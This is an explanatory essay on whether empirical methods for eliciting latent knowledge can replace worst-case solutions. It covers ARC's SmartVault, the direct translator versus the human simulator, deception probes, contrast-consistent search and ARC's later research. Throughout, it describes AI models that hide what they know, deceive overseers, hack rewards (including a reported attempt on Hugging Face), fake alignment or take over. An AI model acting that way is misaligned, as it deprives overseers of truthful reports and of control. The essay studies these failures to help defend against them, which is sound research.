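# Whether Empirical Methods for Eliciting Latent Knowledge Can Stand In for Worst-Case Solutions

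## What latent knowledge is, and two standards for eliciting it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows about things people cannot check for themselves. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its computation but may not state in its answers. The usual formulation of the problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published that December. ARC works on the theory of alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend.

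*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a mild example of the gap. When a user asks a language model what happens if you break a mirror, it answers that you get seven years of bad luck. If the user then asks whether that is true, the same model calls it a superstition. The model has the information, but it has learned to continue text the way text usually continues, and sentences about broken mirrors tend to continue with bad luck. Anyone can catch this mistake, but ELK concerns questions where nobody can tell that the model's answer is wrong.

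Knowledge is latent relative to someone, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) takes that to be whoever asks the questions. The model need not have better sensors than that person. In one of the paper's examples, a drone streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human, so both receive the same signals. The human can't interpret the raw laser points, but the drone may judge the shape and distance of objects from them fairly well.

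### The SmartVault

ARC's usual example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI system does. The system's central part is a predictor, a model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate forecast videos as good or bad, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then looks through many action sequences for one whose forecast the second model rates well.

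That loop uses only pictures of the diamond. Suppose that under one candidate sequence a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens (a detail from *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*) and leaves with the real one. The predictor forecasts an image of the diamond on its pedestal, which is what the camera will show. The human rater sees what looks like a safe diamond and approves the plan. Yet the predictor could hardly have forecast that image without internally working out that a photograph would be in front of the lens.

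Christiano and colleagues don't object to adding cameras, which would help, but a system that searches through very elaborate plans might evade any number of them. If more cameras did suffice, that would be "at best an empirical contingency". They would rather get the information from the predictor by attaching a reporter, an added part that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

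The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, so that people can follow everything it does and easily spot any tampering. People answer the questions, and the reporter learns to match their answers. Researchers hope it will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI takes over and people can no longer follow what the AI does. They call this easy-to-hard generalization.

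### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues test this hope on an imaginary predictor simple enough to reason about. It makes its predictions using a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Once some of the variables are known, the net can be used to calculate how likely each value of the others is. The human also uses a Bayes net, but with different variables. The human's net has a single variable for the diamond's location ("inside the vault", "in a robber's pack", "out of the country"), while the predictor's may have one for every point in space, recording what is there.

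A direct translator converts what the predictor knows into human terms. It searches the points for the diamond and reports which of the human's options covers that location. A human simulator uses only the predictor's variables for the video and the actions, and answers with what a person who saw that video and those actions would conclude. The two answer the question of whether the diamond is still on the pedestal as follows.

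| Case | Is the diamond there? | What a person would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet night | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily covers the lens, then takes it | No | No | No | No |
| A thief fakes the picture flawlessly, then takes it | No | Yes | No | **Yes** |

They differ only in the last row, which cannot enter the training data with a correct label because the labelers believe the diamond is there.

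Let $t(x)$ be the answer that the predictor's own information supports in case $x$, and $h(x)$ the answer a person would give, which serves as the training label. The human simulator returns $h(x)$, so it always matches the label. The direct translator returns $t(x)$, so it is marked wrong wherever $t(x) \neq h(x)$. If the labellers and the predictor are right in every training case, the two reporters earn identical scores. If the labellers make mistakes that the predictor does not, the human simulator scores higher, even though it is the wrong reporter. With three such mistakes in a thousand labels, the direct translator loses three marks for correct answers and the human simulator loses none.

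Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether training would produce the human simulator or the translator. They think it plausible, at first glance, that translation is the more natural way to answer, since the predictor has already computed what is happening in the scene.

The same ambiguity arises wherever feedback comes from a judge who can be fooled. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" because the judge may be software or an institution rather than one person. Their example is a model that learns to classify computer code as correct or incorrect from snippets that a human engineer has labelled. Even if every label is right, the model could have learned either "this code is correct" or "the engineer would call this code correct". These give different answers when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

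They also distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. An answer $y$ to a question about some variable $Y$ is truthful if it is true, and honest if the model's own estimate of $\Pr(Y=y \mid \text{what the model observes})$ is at least as high as its estimate for any other value. A direct translator is honest in this sense, but truthful only to the extent that the predictor is well informed. If the predictor has no knowledge of the theft either, an ELK solution cannot reveal it.

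### When a model "knows" that its answer is wrong

A good deal hangs on the word "knows", for which ARC's report has no formal definition. Christiano and colleagues did not expect to get one before somebody had solved the problem. They use a working test. Anyone who claims that an ELK method has failed must argue that:

1. The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer more or less any hypothetical question that clarifies the terms.
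2. Its answer is unambiguously wrong. Usually this means that the question is about something concrete and the case is a central one, such as a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs.
3. It knows that the answer is wrong. The likeliest sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

The third condition looks circular, and an appendix to the report spells it out. The fact should have observable effects that people roughly understand. It should also matter to the predictor's task, so that if the fact had been different, the best forecast would have been too. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact, and this tracking should be part of why the model does well. Finally, the model should do better in the actual case than it would have if its stated answer had been correct. Suppose the lighting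 in the vault flickers too faintly for any rater to notice, and a photograph of the diamond does not flicker. A forecast without the flicker scores well if a photograph covers the lens and worse if the real diamond is in view. If a predictor leaves out the flicker for that reason and then reports that the diamond is in view, its report clearly contradicts its forecast.

Christiano and colleagues offer these as marks of a clear case. They do not claim that knowledge requires all of these marks, or that they could test for them in an arbitrary model, and human judgement has to settle disputed cases. They also consider only "narrow" questions, meaning ones that already mean something to the person asking. If someone secretly replaces a chair with an identical one, a reporter must not explain the resemblance by saying that it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it. They leave philosophers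 to decide how many new parts make a new chair.

### Activations, probes and AUROC

Researchers can read a real neural network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, but these numbers have no labels saying what they represent. At each of its layers, a language model computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. If the model has determined that a statement is false, some pattern in those vectors may reflect this even when its answer does not. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which applies the ideas of the direct translator and the human simulator to language models, cites earlier experiments as evidence that relevant knowledge is often present before a model's outputs express it reliably.

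A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to find such a pattern. The commonest kind, logistic regression, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a + b)}}$$

Here $a$ is the vector of activations, $w$ the weights and $b$ a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$, but not the network itself, until $p$ is high for examples with one label (say "deceptive") and low for the rest. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) fitted probes of this type to the activations at every layer, recorded at the last token of each honest or deceptive response. Some other methods, such as contrast-consistent search, look for a direction in the activations without using labels.

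Their main measure, and the usual one in this field, is AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). It is the probability that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. For example, suppose a probe scores five clips from the vault. It gives 0.9 and 0.4 to the two clips in which a thief has tampered with the camera, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three clean ones. There are six ways to pair a tampered clip with a clean one, and the tampered clip scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore five out of six, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

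AUROC measures only ranking. Using the probe still requires choosing a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. A threshold of 0.5 catches one of the two tampered clips and wrongly flags one of the three clean ones, giving a sensitivity of 1/2 and a false-positive rate of 1/3. A threshold of 0.35 catches both tampered clips with the same false positive. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including some that nobody would use in practice.

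Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which clips the thief tampered with. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 for a model with a billion parameters, on responses whose labels the experimenters already had. That is evidence of a very strong signal on those responses. But a probe is in effect a very small reporter, and the direct translator and the human simulator would both have an AUROC of exactly 1 on the first three rows of the table above. A good score also falls short of establishing ARC's marks of knowledge. It shows that some feature of the activations correlates with the fact, but not whether the model relies on that feature for its task. Testing that takes a different experiment, such as altering the feature and checking how the output changes.

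### The two standards

An empirical method is one that people trust because it has worked on the models and data they tried it on. Researchers also call this the average-case standard. Most machine learning uses this standard, and a high AUROC on a varied set of test cases is typical evidence that a method meets it.

ARC set itself a harder goal, which was to find a training strategy that gets a model to report what it knows "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally". SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters step by step. ARC's researchers treat the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" describes a way the predictor might work inside that would make the strategy yield a bad reporter. The breaker's description must be coherent and physically possible, but it need not be likely. The imaginary predictor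 with its Bayes net is one such description, and training on easy questions fails in that case. The builder's strategy must also produce a model that runs about as fast and does its original task about as well as one trained without the extra question-answering, for a similar amount of computation.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst. One is the fear that an AI might work against its overseers. Another, as in cryptography, is the desire for a solution that doesn't depend on convenient assumptions.

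No number of successful experiments can meet the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) standard, because the next model might work differently inside. However, a counterexample on paper does not show that a method fails on any existing model. ARC grants that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models, but sees a compensating benefit in being able to get through many ideas quickly. The empirical approach is difficult because its tests need known answers. In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, and contrasted it with failures such as deception and jailbreaks, for which public benchmarks exist.

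The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since dropped most of the strategies in the 2021 report, according to its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, but the standard has survived in a more mathematical form. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account from June 2026, gives the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For instance, a low error on a hundred random inputs does not justify concluding that the average error is low. Taken strictly, the rule forbids generalising from tested cases to untested ones, which empirical methods depend on. The same account allows this generalisation for data about the outside world, on the ground that training has optimised the model to look good to people and nothing has optimised nature that way.

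### What "stand in for" could mean

Nobody has a worst-case solution. When ARC's report came out, Christiano put the chance that one is possible at perhaps 50%, and the June 2026 account still describes a pipeline that its author hopes for. So researchers will have to rely partly on empirical methods for now, and the important question is how much those methods can be expected to do.

The strongest claim would be that empirical methods can permanently replace a worst-case solution, which would require them to keep working as models grow far beyond what people can check. Christiano and colleagues found that some people who expect alignment to turn out well hope for this. These optimists think that training on easy questions may generalise to hard ones, or that studying networks' internals may give access to their latent knowledge, and that the troublesome predictors may never appear.

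They describe other optimists who concede that ELK will be a real problem for superintelligent systems but hope to need only a stopgap. Developers would train weaker systems by breaking tasks into pieces people can understand, and those systems would help find something better, possibly by solving alignment themselves. An empirical method would have to work until then, so developers would want to know roughly when it would stop working and whether anyone would notice.

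The least demanding role for an elicitation method is as one safeguard among several, alongside extra cameras, human reviewers and limits on what the AI may do. It then doesn't need to catch everything, only some things that the other safeguards miss. But a reporter that has become a human simulator accepts the same flawless fake that a human reviewer accepts, so adding it to the reviewer makes a vault no safer against a thief who uses such a fake.

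## The argument that only a worst-case solution can be trusted

ARC's researchers give up on a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it would produce a bad reporter, such as a human simulator. They search for these cases by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. Each round has five steps. Christiano and colleagues illustrate them with the obvious strategy of training a reporter on easy questions.

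1. The builder proposes a strategy. People label only the vault scenes they are sure about, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels.
2. The breaker describes a test case, filling in only the details that bear on whether the strategy works. Here the predictor makes its forecasts with one Bayes net, and the people answer questions with another.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in this test case, which is the direct translator.
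4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead, which is the human simulator.
5. The builder tries to show that this would not happen, either by pressing for details until the story contradicts itself or by arguing that training would produce the translator after all.

If the builder succeeds, the breaker has to think of another test case. Otherwise the builder has to think of another strategy.

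The breaker wins this round because the builder can do little at the fifth step. With correct labels, the two reporters have the same loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), so training on those labels does not favor the translator. The builder also cannot object that few real predictors are Bayes nets, since the rules allow unlikely test cases.

The builder next proposes getting labels from someone who knows more than the viewers do. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them, while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the label wrong, and the direct translator gets it right. The breaker answers with a reporter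 that imitates a much more diligent person, who checks all hundred. This reporter matches the operator's labels, but it would miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

So the builder gives people AI assistants that teach them such facts. The breaker replies that training a network to make predictions may take less computation than acquiring the same knowledge through science that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues imagine a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. A model that could explain why a protein folds as it does might need far more computation to train. Since ARC allows only a small amount of extra computation, the predictor could still contain knowledge that the assistants have not managed to explain.

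The game treats all of these strategies as equally defeated, though some would fail less often than others. Training on easy questions is vulnerable to any fake that fools a viewer. By the breaker's own account, labels from the operator leave only attacks that people could not have thought of, and AI assistants reduce these further. These improvements would help a developer a good deal if its AI could not yet devise the remaining attacks.

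Some of the breaker's victories are also less certain than others. One strategy penalizes a reporter for giving inconsistent answers about different scenes. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to look consistent under whatever checks people can apply, and that for a sufficiently complicated predictor this might take less computation than honest translation. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would favour the translator.

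### What a counterexample proves

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a strategy is a worst-case solution, however improbable the case is. The chance of actually ending up with a bad reporter is another matter. If $P$ stands for a way the predictor might work, then

$$\Pr(\text{bad reporter}) = \sum_{P} \Pr(P)\,\Pr(\text{bad reporter} \mid P)$$

The breaker's argument shows that, for one particular predictor $P$, we have no reason to assume that training has zero chance of producing a human simulator. It doesn't show how large that chance is, or how likely developers are to build a predictor like $P$. The same counterexample is therefore compatible with very different risks. If a tenth of the predictors that developers might build were like $P$, and training on them produced a human simulator half the time, they would add five percentage points to the chance of failure. If only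 one in ten thousand were like $P$, they would add 0.005 points.

Christiano and colleagues give some reasons to think the chance is not tiny. They expect a real predictor to be a mess of rules of thumb, deductions and other algorithms, but they think it pretty likely that these will include something like inference in a Bayes net. They found similar counterexamples in several other simple test cases. They would also find it weird if a strategy worked on messy predictors but failed on a tidy one, since nothing about a Bayes net forces a reporter to lie. These are judgements about probability, and the 2021 report includes no experiments to support them.

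Winning the game would not be a proof either. In 2021, ARC was looking for a strategy for which its researchers could not think of a counterexample after trying hard. In Christiano's essay *My research methodology*, an algorithm passes a similar test if nobody can tell a plausible story about how it leads to a model that strategically deceives people and resists correction. People can overlook such a story, and Christiano and colleagues describe a strategy that survives the game as ready for testing in practice. So ARC's original standard, like experiments, relied on trying to break a strategy and failing. Its advantage over experiments is that the breaker can use predictors that nobody can build yet.

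### ARC's reasons, and how they look in 2026

The main reason for demanding a worst-case solution is the fear that methods that work for human-level AI may fail soon after AI passes that level, before anyone can develop a replacement. Methods that assume an AI cannot outsmart people are the clearest examples. A probe trained on human labels could fail the same way, because the labels are only as good as the labelers' understanding.

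After returning to ARC as executive director, Christiano (2026) guessed in *Returning to ARC* that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that people cannot use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. The estimate covers much more than eliciting knowledge, but it is relevant here because Christiano helped set the worst-case standard. It implies a 70–80% chance that existing methods could in principle last that long, though he adds that developers might still fail to apply them well enough.

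He also expects the existing methods to fail together if they fail at all. Very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards no matter how developers adjust the details, and then every attempt to steer training would fail at once. Monitoring would stop working when people can no longer recognize malicious behaviour even after an untrusted AI has pointed it out.

ARC's second reason is that clear warnings may not come until the danger is very close. Warnings that AI systems misbehave are now common. Christiano's example is a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to get reward. He thinks nothing conceptually surprising would have to change for such a model to try to take over the US government. But a break-in is evidence about how a model behaves, and people also need to know whether a reporter is still telling them the truth. When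 a human simulator is wrong, it agrees with what people already believe, so they are unlikely to notice. The worry about a lack of warning is therefore still reasonable for elicitation, though it has become less convincing for misbehaviour in general.

The third reason is that rapid progress would leave little time to find a replacement. Christiano expects that even successful efforts would delay dangerous systems by months or years rather than decades, and he thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not. AI systems would help with the research, but he expects scarce human attention to limit how much people could use them. This is a stronger argument for starting on a replacement early than for insisting on a worst-case solution, because rapid progress also leaves less time to find a worst-case solution.

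The remaining reasons are practical. An ambitious goal narrows the search, if it is attainable. Researchers who work on paper can study problems that today's models are too weak to exhibit, and they can get through ideas quickly. In a contest in early 2022, the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for eliciting latent knowledge. It gave prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to 32 of them and honourable mentions of $1,000 to another 24, for a total of $274,000. Training and testing 197 reporters would have taken much more effort. But neither the contest nor later research produced a worst-case solution, so working on paper has mostly helped researchers rule ideas out quickly.

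### Objections to the standard

Perhaps no strategy can meet the standard. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that one could at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. His co-authors had different views. ARC answered that even failure could show researchers where the difficulty lies, if the breaker found a test case that defeated every algorithm anyone could think of and made ELK no longer seem like it should be possible.

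One researcher's 2026 account of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) discusses a more specific reason for doubt, which comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can learn anything from the code except what it outputs for each input. If an adversary scrambled a neural network like this, studying its finished weights would be hopeless. ARC plans to get around the problem by watching the network during training and recording each new structure as it forms. That makes the goal more attainable but also narrower, because an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights could not use the method.

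Another objection is that the worst-case standard ignores helpful properties of real networks. They may tend to represent facts like "the diamond is gone" in an easily readable form, which a method could use. In *My research methodology*, Christiano answers that most techniques already depend on facts of this kind, such as what networks learn, how they generalize and how they change with scale. He wants a method that works however those facts turn out. The two sides therefore disagree about whether easily readable representations would persist as models grow. Neither can settle this by describing imaginary predictors, but experiments can at least establish whether such representations exist in current models.

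Researchers may also fail to find a worst-case method in time. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC is betting that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he puts at less than even odds. Counting smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's next few years of work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%.

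Christiano thinks looking for a worst-case solution is a good use of a small organisation's time, because he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup if more conventional methods break down. He also thinks that if ARC's bet is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. This is a good argument for funding ARC, but it does not imply that everyone else should wait for a worst-case solution, and Christiano says it makes sense for many people to work on existing methods.

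### What ARC's later work would guarantee

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now spends most of its effort on explaining why a network behaves as it does. Its researchers want mechanistic explanations, which come from analysing the network's weights and follow ARC's rule against generalising from observed behaviour. In announcing an earlier paper, ARC described formalising the "presumption of independence" as central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The presumption is that quantities are unrelated until someone finds a reason they should be related. An estimate built this way is called a heuristic argument. Unlike a proof, it can change when someone points out a structure it missed.

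The 2026 account of ARC's work has an example from number theory. Let $\lambda(i)$ be $+1$ if the number $i$ has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of $\lambda$ over the numbers from 1 to $2^{30}$, which is about a billion. Suppose 1,000 of them are checked at random and their values add up to 60. The sampling estimate is $60/1000 = 0.06$, which assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The heuristic estimate starts from the presumption that $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common and that the values are unrelated, so the checked numbers add 60 to the total and the unchecked ones are expected to add 0. That gives $60/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000006.

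The part of this programme closest to ELK is mechanistic anomaly detection. In the SmartVault, researchers would first find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts an image of a diamond in ordinary cases, which should involve a diamond being in front of the camera. If a new forecast also showed a diamond but that explanation did not account for it, the system would raise an alarm. This could catch the photograph over the lens without needing a reporter to answer questions. According to the 2026 account, a working version would cure reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by illegitimate means, and deceptive alignment, in which it behaves well in training because it is pursuing some other goal. However, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has put it "mostly on the back burner".

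ARC has made more progress on estimating rare outputs. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million. The chance that 10,000 random tests will all miss it is $(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}$, or about 99%. A mechanistic estimate could reveal the danger without anyone finding a catastrophic input, and developers could then train the model to lower the estimate. *Heuristic explanations*, an outside summary, describes the goal as making predictions about a network's outputs that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. According to the summary, achieving this for properties that matter to safety should allow alignment methods with worst-case certificates.

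Even so, the certificate would cover only what developers had asked about. Somebody would still have to define a catastrophe, which the 2026 account describes as the most neglected part of the plan. Success also would not guarantee that all later systems are safe. A researcher who had returned to ARC points out in a 2026 comment on Matolcsi (2025), *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, that an aligned AI might build another AI and fail to align it.

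### What exists by late 2026

So far ARC has results for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. They estimated a network's average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve. The usual method is to run many inputs through the network and average the outputs. They instead approximated how the activations are distributed at each layer, and used that to calculate the distribution at the next. The approximation includes the average of each activation, how activations vary together, and higher-order cumulants, which describe departures from a bell curve.

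For a network with $n$ neurons in each layer, their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, so the speedup grows with width. Their proof covers a fixed number of layers, sufficiently small errors and polynomial activation functions. The error is averaged over random choices of the weights, so the guarantee is about typical random networks, and an unusual one could still have a much larger error.

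In experiments with networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The algorithm also estimated the probabilities of rare outputs, around two in a million, with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 samples. For events that rare, sampling with the same amount of computation is worse than guessing zero.

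Wu and colleagues list trained networks among the open problems, along with networks that are narrow, very deep, or chosen by an adversary. Real data is also an open problem, because they had an exact formula for the distribution of inputs and nobody has one for what people type into a chatbot. They used their estimates to train a tiny network to copy a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method loses its guarantees once the weights are no longer random.

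*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes some purely mathematical problems on which ARC has also matched sampling, including random instances of #3-SAT, the problem of counting the ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. The harder step is to explain the structure that training puts into a network. In ARC's 2026 account, the author writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

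Trained networks, unlike random ones, learn facts about the world, which poses another problem. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda, makes this one of his main objections. Analysis cannot derive the fact that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", so an explanation has to include it as an assumption. But an explanation might then also include the assumption that the model always behaves nicely when asked, which could conceal deception.

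The ARC researcher replies to Matolcsi that the method should prefer simple facts about the data and derive the network's behaviour from them. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but the claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not select it. The argument seems plausible, but ARC has not tested it. The researcher says ARC could do so fairly quickly once it can explain networks in settings with no outside data, such as a chess program. ARC cannot do that yet. Even a simple probe can sometimes extract a fact from a trained language model, but nothing in ARC's programme can do so yet.

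### What the research offers without a solution

Christiano and colleagues argued from the start that worst-case research would be worth doing even if nobody found a solution. A clear account of how a strategy could fail gives experimenters something specific to measure. For example, they can check whether a reporter's errors are the ones a human would make, a test they might not have thought of without the idea of a human simulator. The research also produces strategies that developers can try if experiments show that their current methods are failing.

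It may also help people judge how far to trust other safety techniques. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and knowing where ELK fails helps to identify what the judge could never find out. And if people eventually hand the problem over to AI systems, earlier work on it would help them to decide which parts to delegate and to oversee the results.

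## Experiments on finding truth in activations without labels

Finding truth in a model's activations without human labels would avoid the mistakes in those labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a method for this, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They meant it for the models of the time, not as a worst-case solution.

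### How CCS works

CCS relies on the fact that the answer to a clear yes-or-no question cannot be both "Yes" and "No". It has four steps.

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, meaning two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the language model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Normalize the activations. Take all the texts that end in "Yes", subtract their average activation from each, and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same separately for the texts that end in "No".
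4. Train a probe on the normalized activations. It has the same form as logistic regression, but there are no labels to match. Training instead minimizes the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\,p_i^-\}^2\Big)$$

Here $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" texts for question $i$. The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every text, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing one of the two probabilities toward 0. The confidence term is not enough alone either, since a probe could satisfy it by giving 0 to every text.

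This example uses two questions and an imaginary model whose activation is a single number. The number starts at 5 if the text ends in "Yes" and at 1 if it ends in "No", then goes up by 1 if the text is true or down by 1 if it is false. The last two columns show the probabilities from two probes, one with weight $w = 2$ and the other with $w = -2$.

| Text | True? | Activation | Normalized | $w=2$ | $w=-2$ |
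|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | Yes | 6 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Are cats mammals? No | No | 0 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Is 22+59=237? Yes | No | 4 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Is 22+59=237? No | Yes | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Without normalization, a probe could give 1 to every activation above 3 and 0 to the rest. Its loss would be zero, but it would mark "Yes" as the true answer to both questions. Subtracting each group's average from its activations, 5 for the "Yes" texts and 1 for the "No" texts, removes the difference between the groups and leaves only the difference between true and false texts.

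The probe with a weight of 2 gives each pair probabilities that add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero and the loss is $0.12^2$, or about 0.014. To answer a question, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$. This gives 0.88 for the cats and 0.12 for the sum, so the answers are "Yes" and "No", both correct.

However, the probe with a weight of −2 has the same loss and gets both questions wrong. CCS sorts statements into two groups but does not determine which group is the true one. In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both possibilities and kept whichever gave the higher accuracy. This uses the correct answers to a small extent and means no probe can score below 50%. They also describe a way to tell which group is true without labels. Since the two "Yes" texts in the example fall into different groups, one of them must be false, and so must a statement that joins them with "and". Whichever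 group that joint statement falls into is the false one. This requires a model that can handle such combinations.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They compared it with zero-shot prompting, in which the model answers directly without seeing examples, and adjusted the cut-off so that each model chose each answer half the time. They also trained logistic regression on the same activations with the correct labels, as a ceiling. The table gives average accuracies in per cent for five of the models. It excludes the sixth, T0, because it had already trained on nine of the ten datasets.

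| Model | Direct answers | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.0 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The average gain of 4 points comes mostly from T5, and the other four models gained less than 2 points on average. CCS closed only about a quarter of the gap between direct answers and the probe trained with labels. Still, it was not obvious that a method with no labels could compete with the models' own answers. CCS was also about half as sensitive to prompt wording. A probe trained on one dataset often worked on others, which suggests that it had found more than a quirk of one dataset.

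For eliciting latent knowledge, the more relevant test is whether CCS still works when a model's answers are wrong. Burns and colleagues put several absurd answers before each question, including that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, hoping that the models would imitate them and answer incorrectly. Most models were barely affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly from 82.1% to 83.8%.

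The prefix may have confused UnifiedQA simply because it was unusual, since Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. This weakens the apparent evidence that the model represented correct answers that it didn't give. The result also held only for activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. On activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

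Burns and colleagues separated activations from outputs more clearly with DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in hidden words. They gave it product reviews with no words hidden and the label in the middle of the text, so its output at the last token should have had little to do with the answer. Reading an answer from that output was 71.6% accurate, while CCS reached 93.7%. So CCS can recover information that a model's output does not express well. But nothing in DeBERTa's training rewarded concealing information, and Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that lie.

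### Why Burns expected more

Collin Burns thinks this kind of search could eventually recover the beliefs of models that know more than people do. He argues that keeping track of truth helps a model predict text, because the next sentence of a passage that has been true so far will probably be true as well. He also points out that neural networks often represent useful features in a simple way, sometimes as a single direction in the activations, as researchers have found for the sentiment of a text. Finally, few other features behave like truth, which reverses when someone negates a statement.

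None of this guarantees that a model will represent the truth of statements that people cannot evaluate. Burns imagines prompting a very capable model with many hard questions and their correct answers. He expects it to continue with correct answers, which would require it to represent which answers are correct. He put about a 75–80% chance on such models representing truth in roughly this way, or on developers being able to easily modify them to do so.

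He also expects a model to have other truth-like features, including one for what a human would say. He thinks there will be few enough for researchers to list them all and then pick the right one. He usually imagines that this choice would take one to three bits of extra information, enough to distinguish two to eight candidates, though he thinks even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would be manageable. Questions that no human can answer could help researchers choose, because a feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 0.5 on them, while a feature for the model's own beliefs should give confident answers. If this worked, it would separate a direct translator from a human simulator without labels for those questions.

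These are predictions, and Burns is careful to separate them from his results. He says the experiments do not show that:

- future models will represent truth simply when people do not know the answer;
- existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense;
- CCS can distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say;
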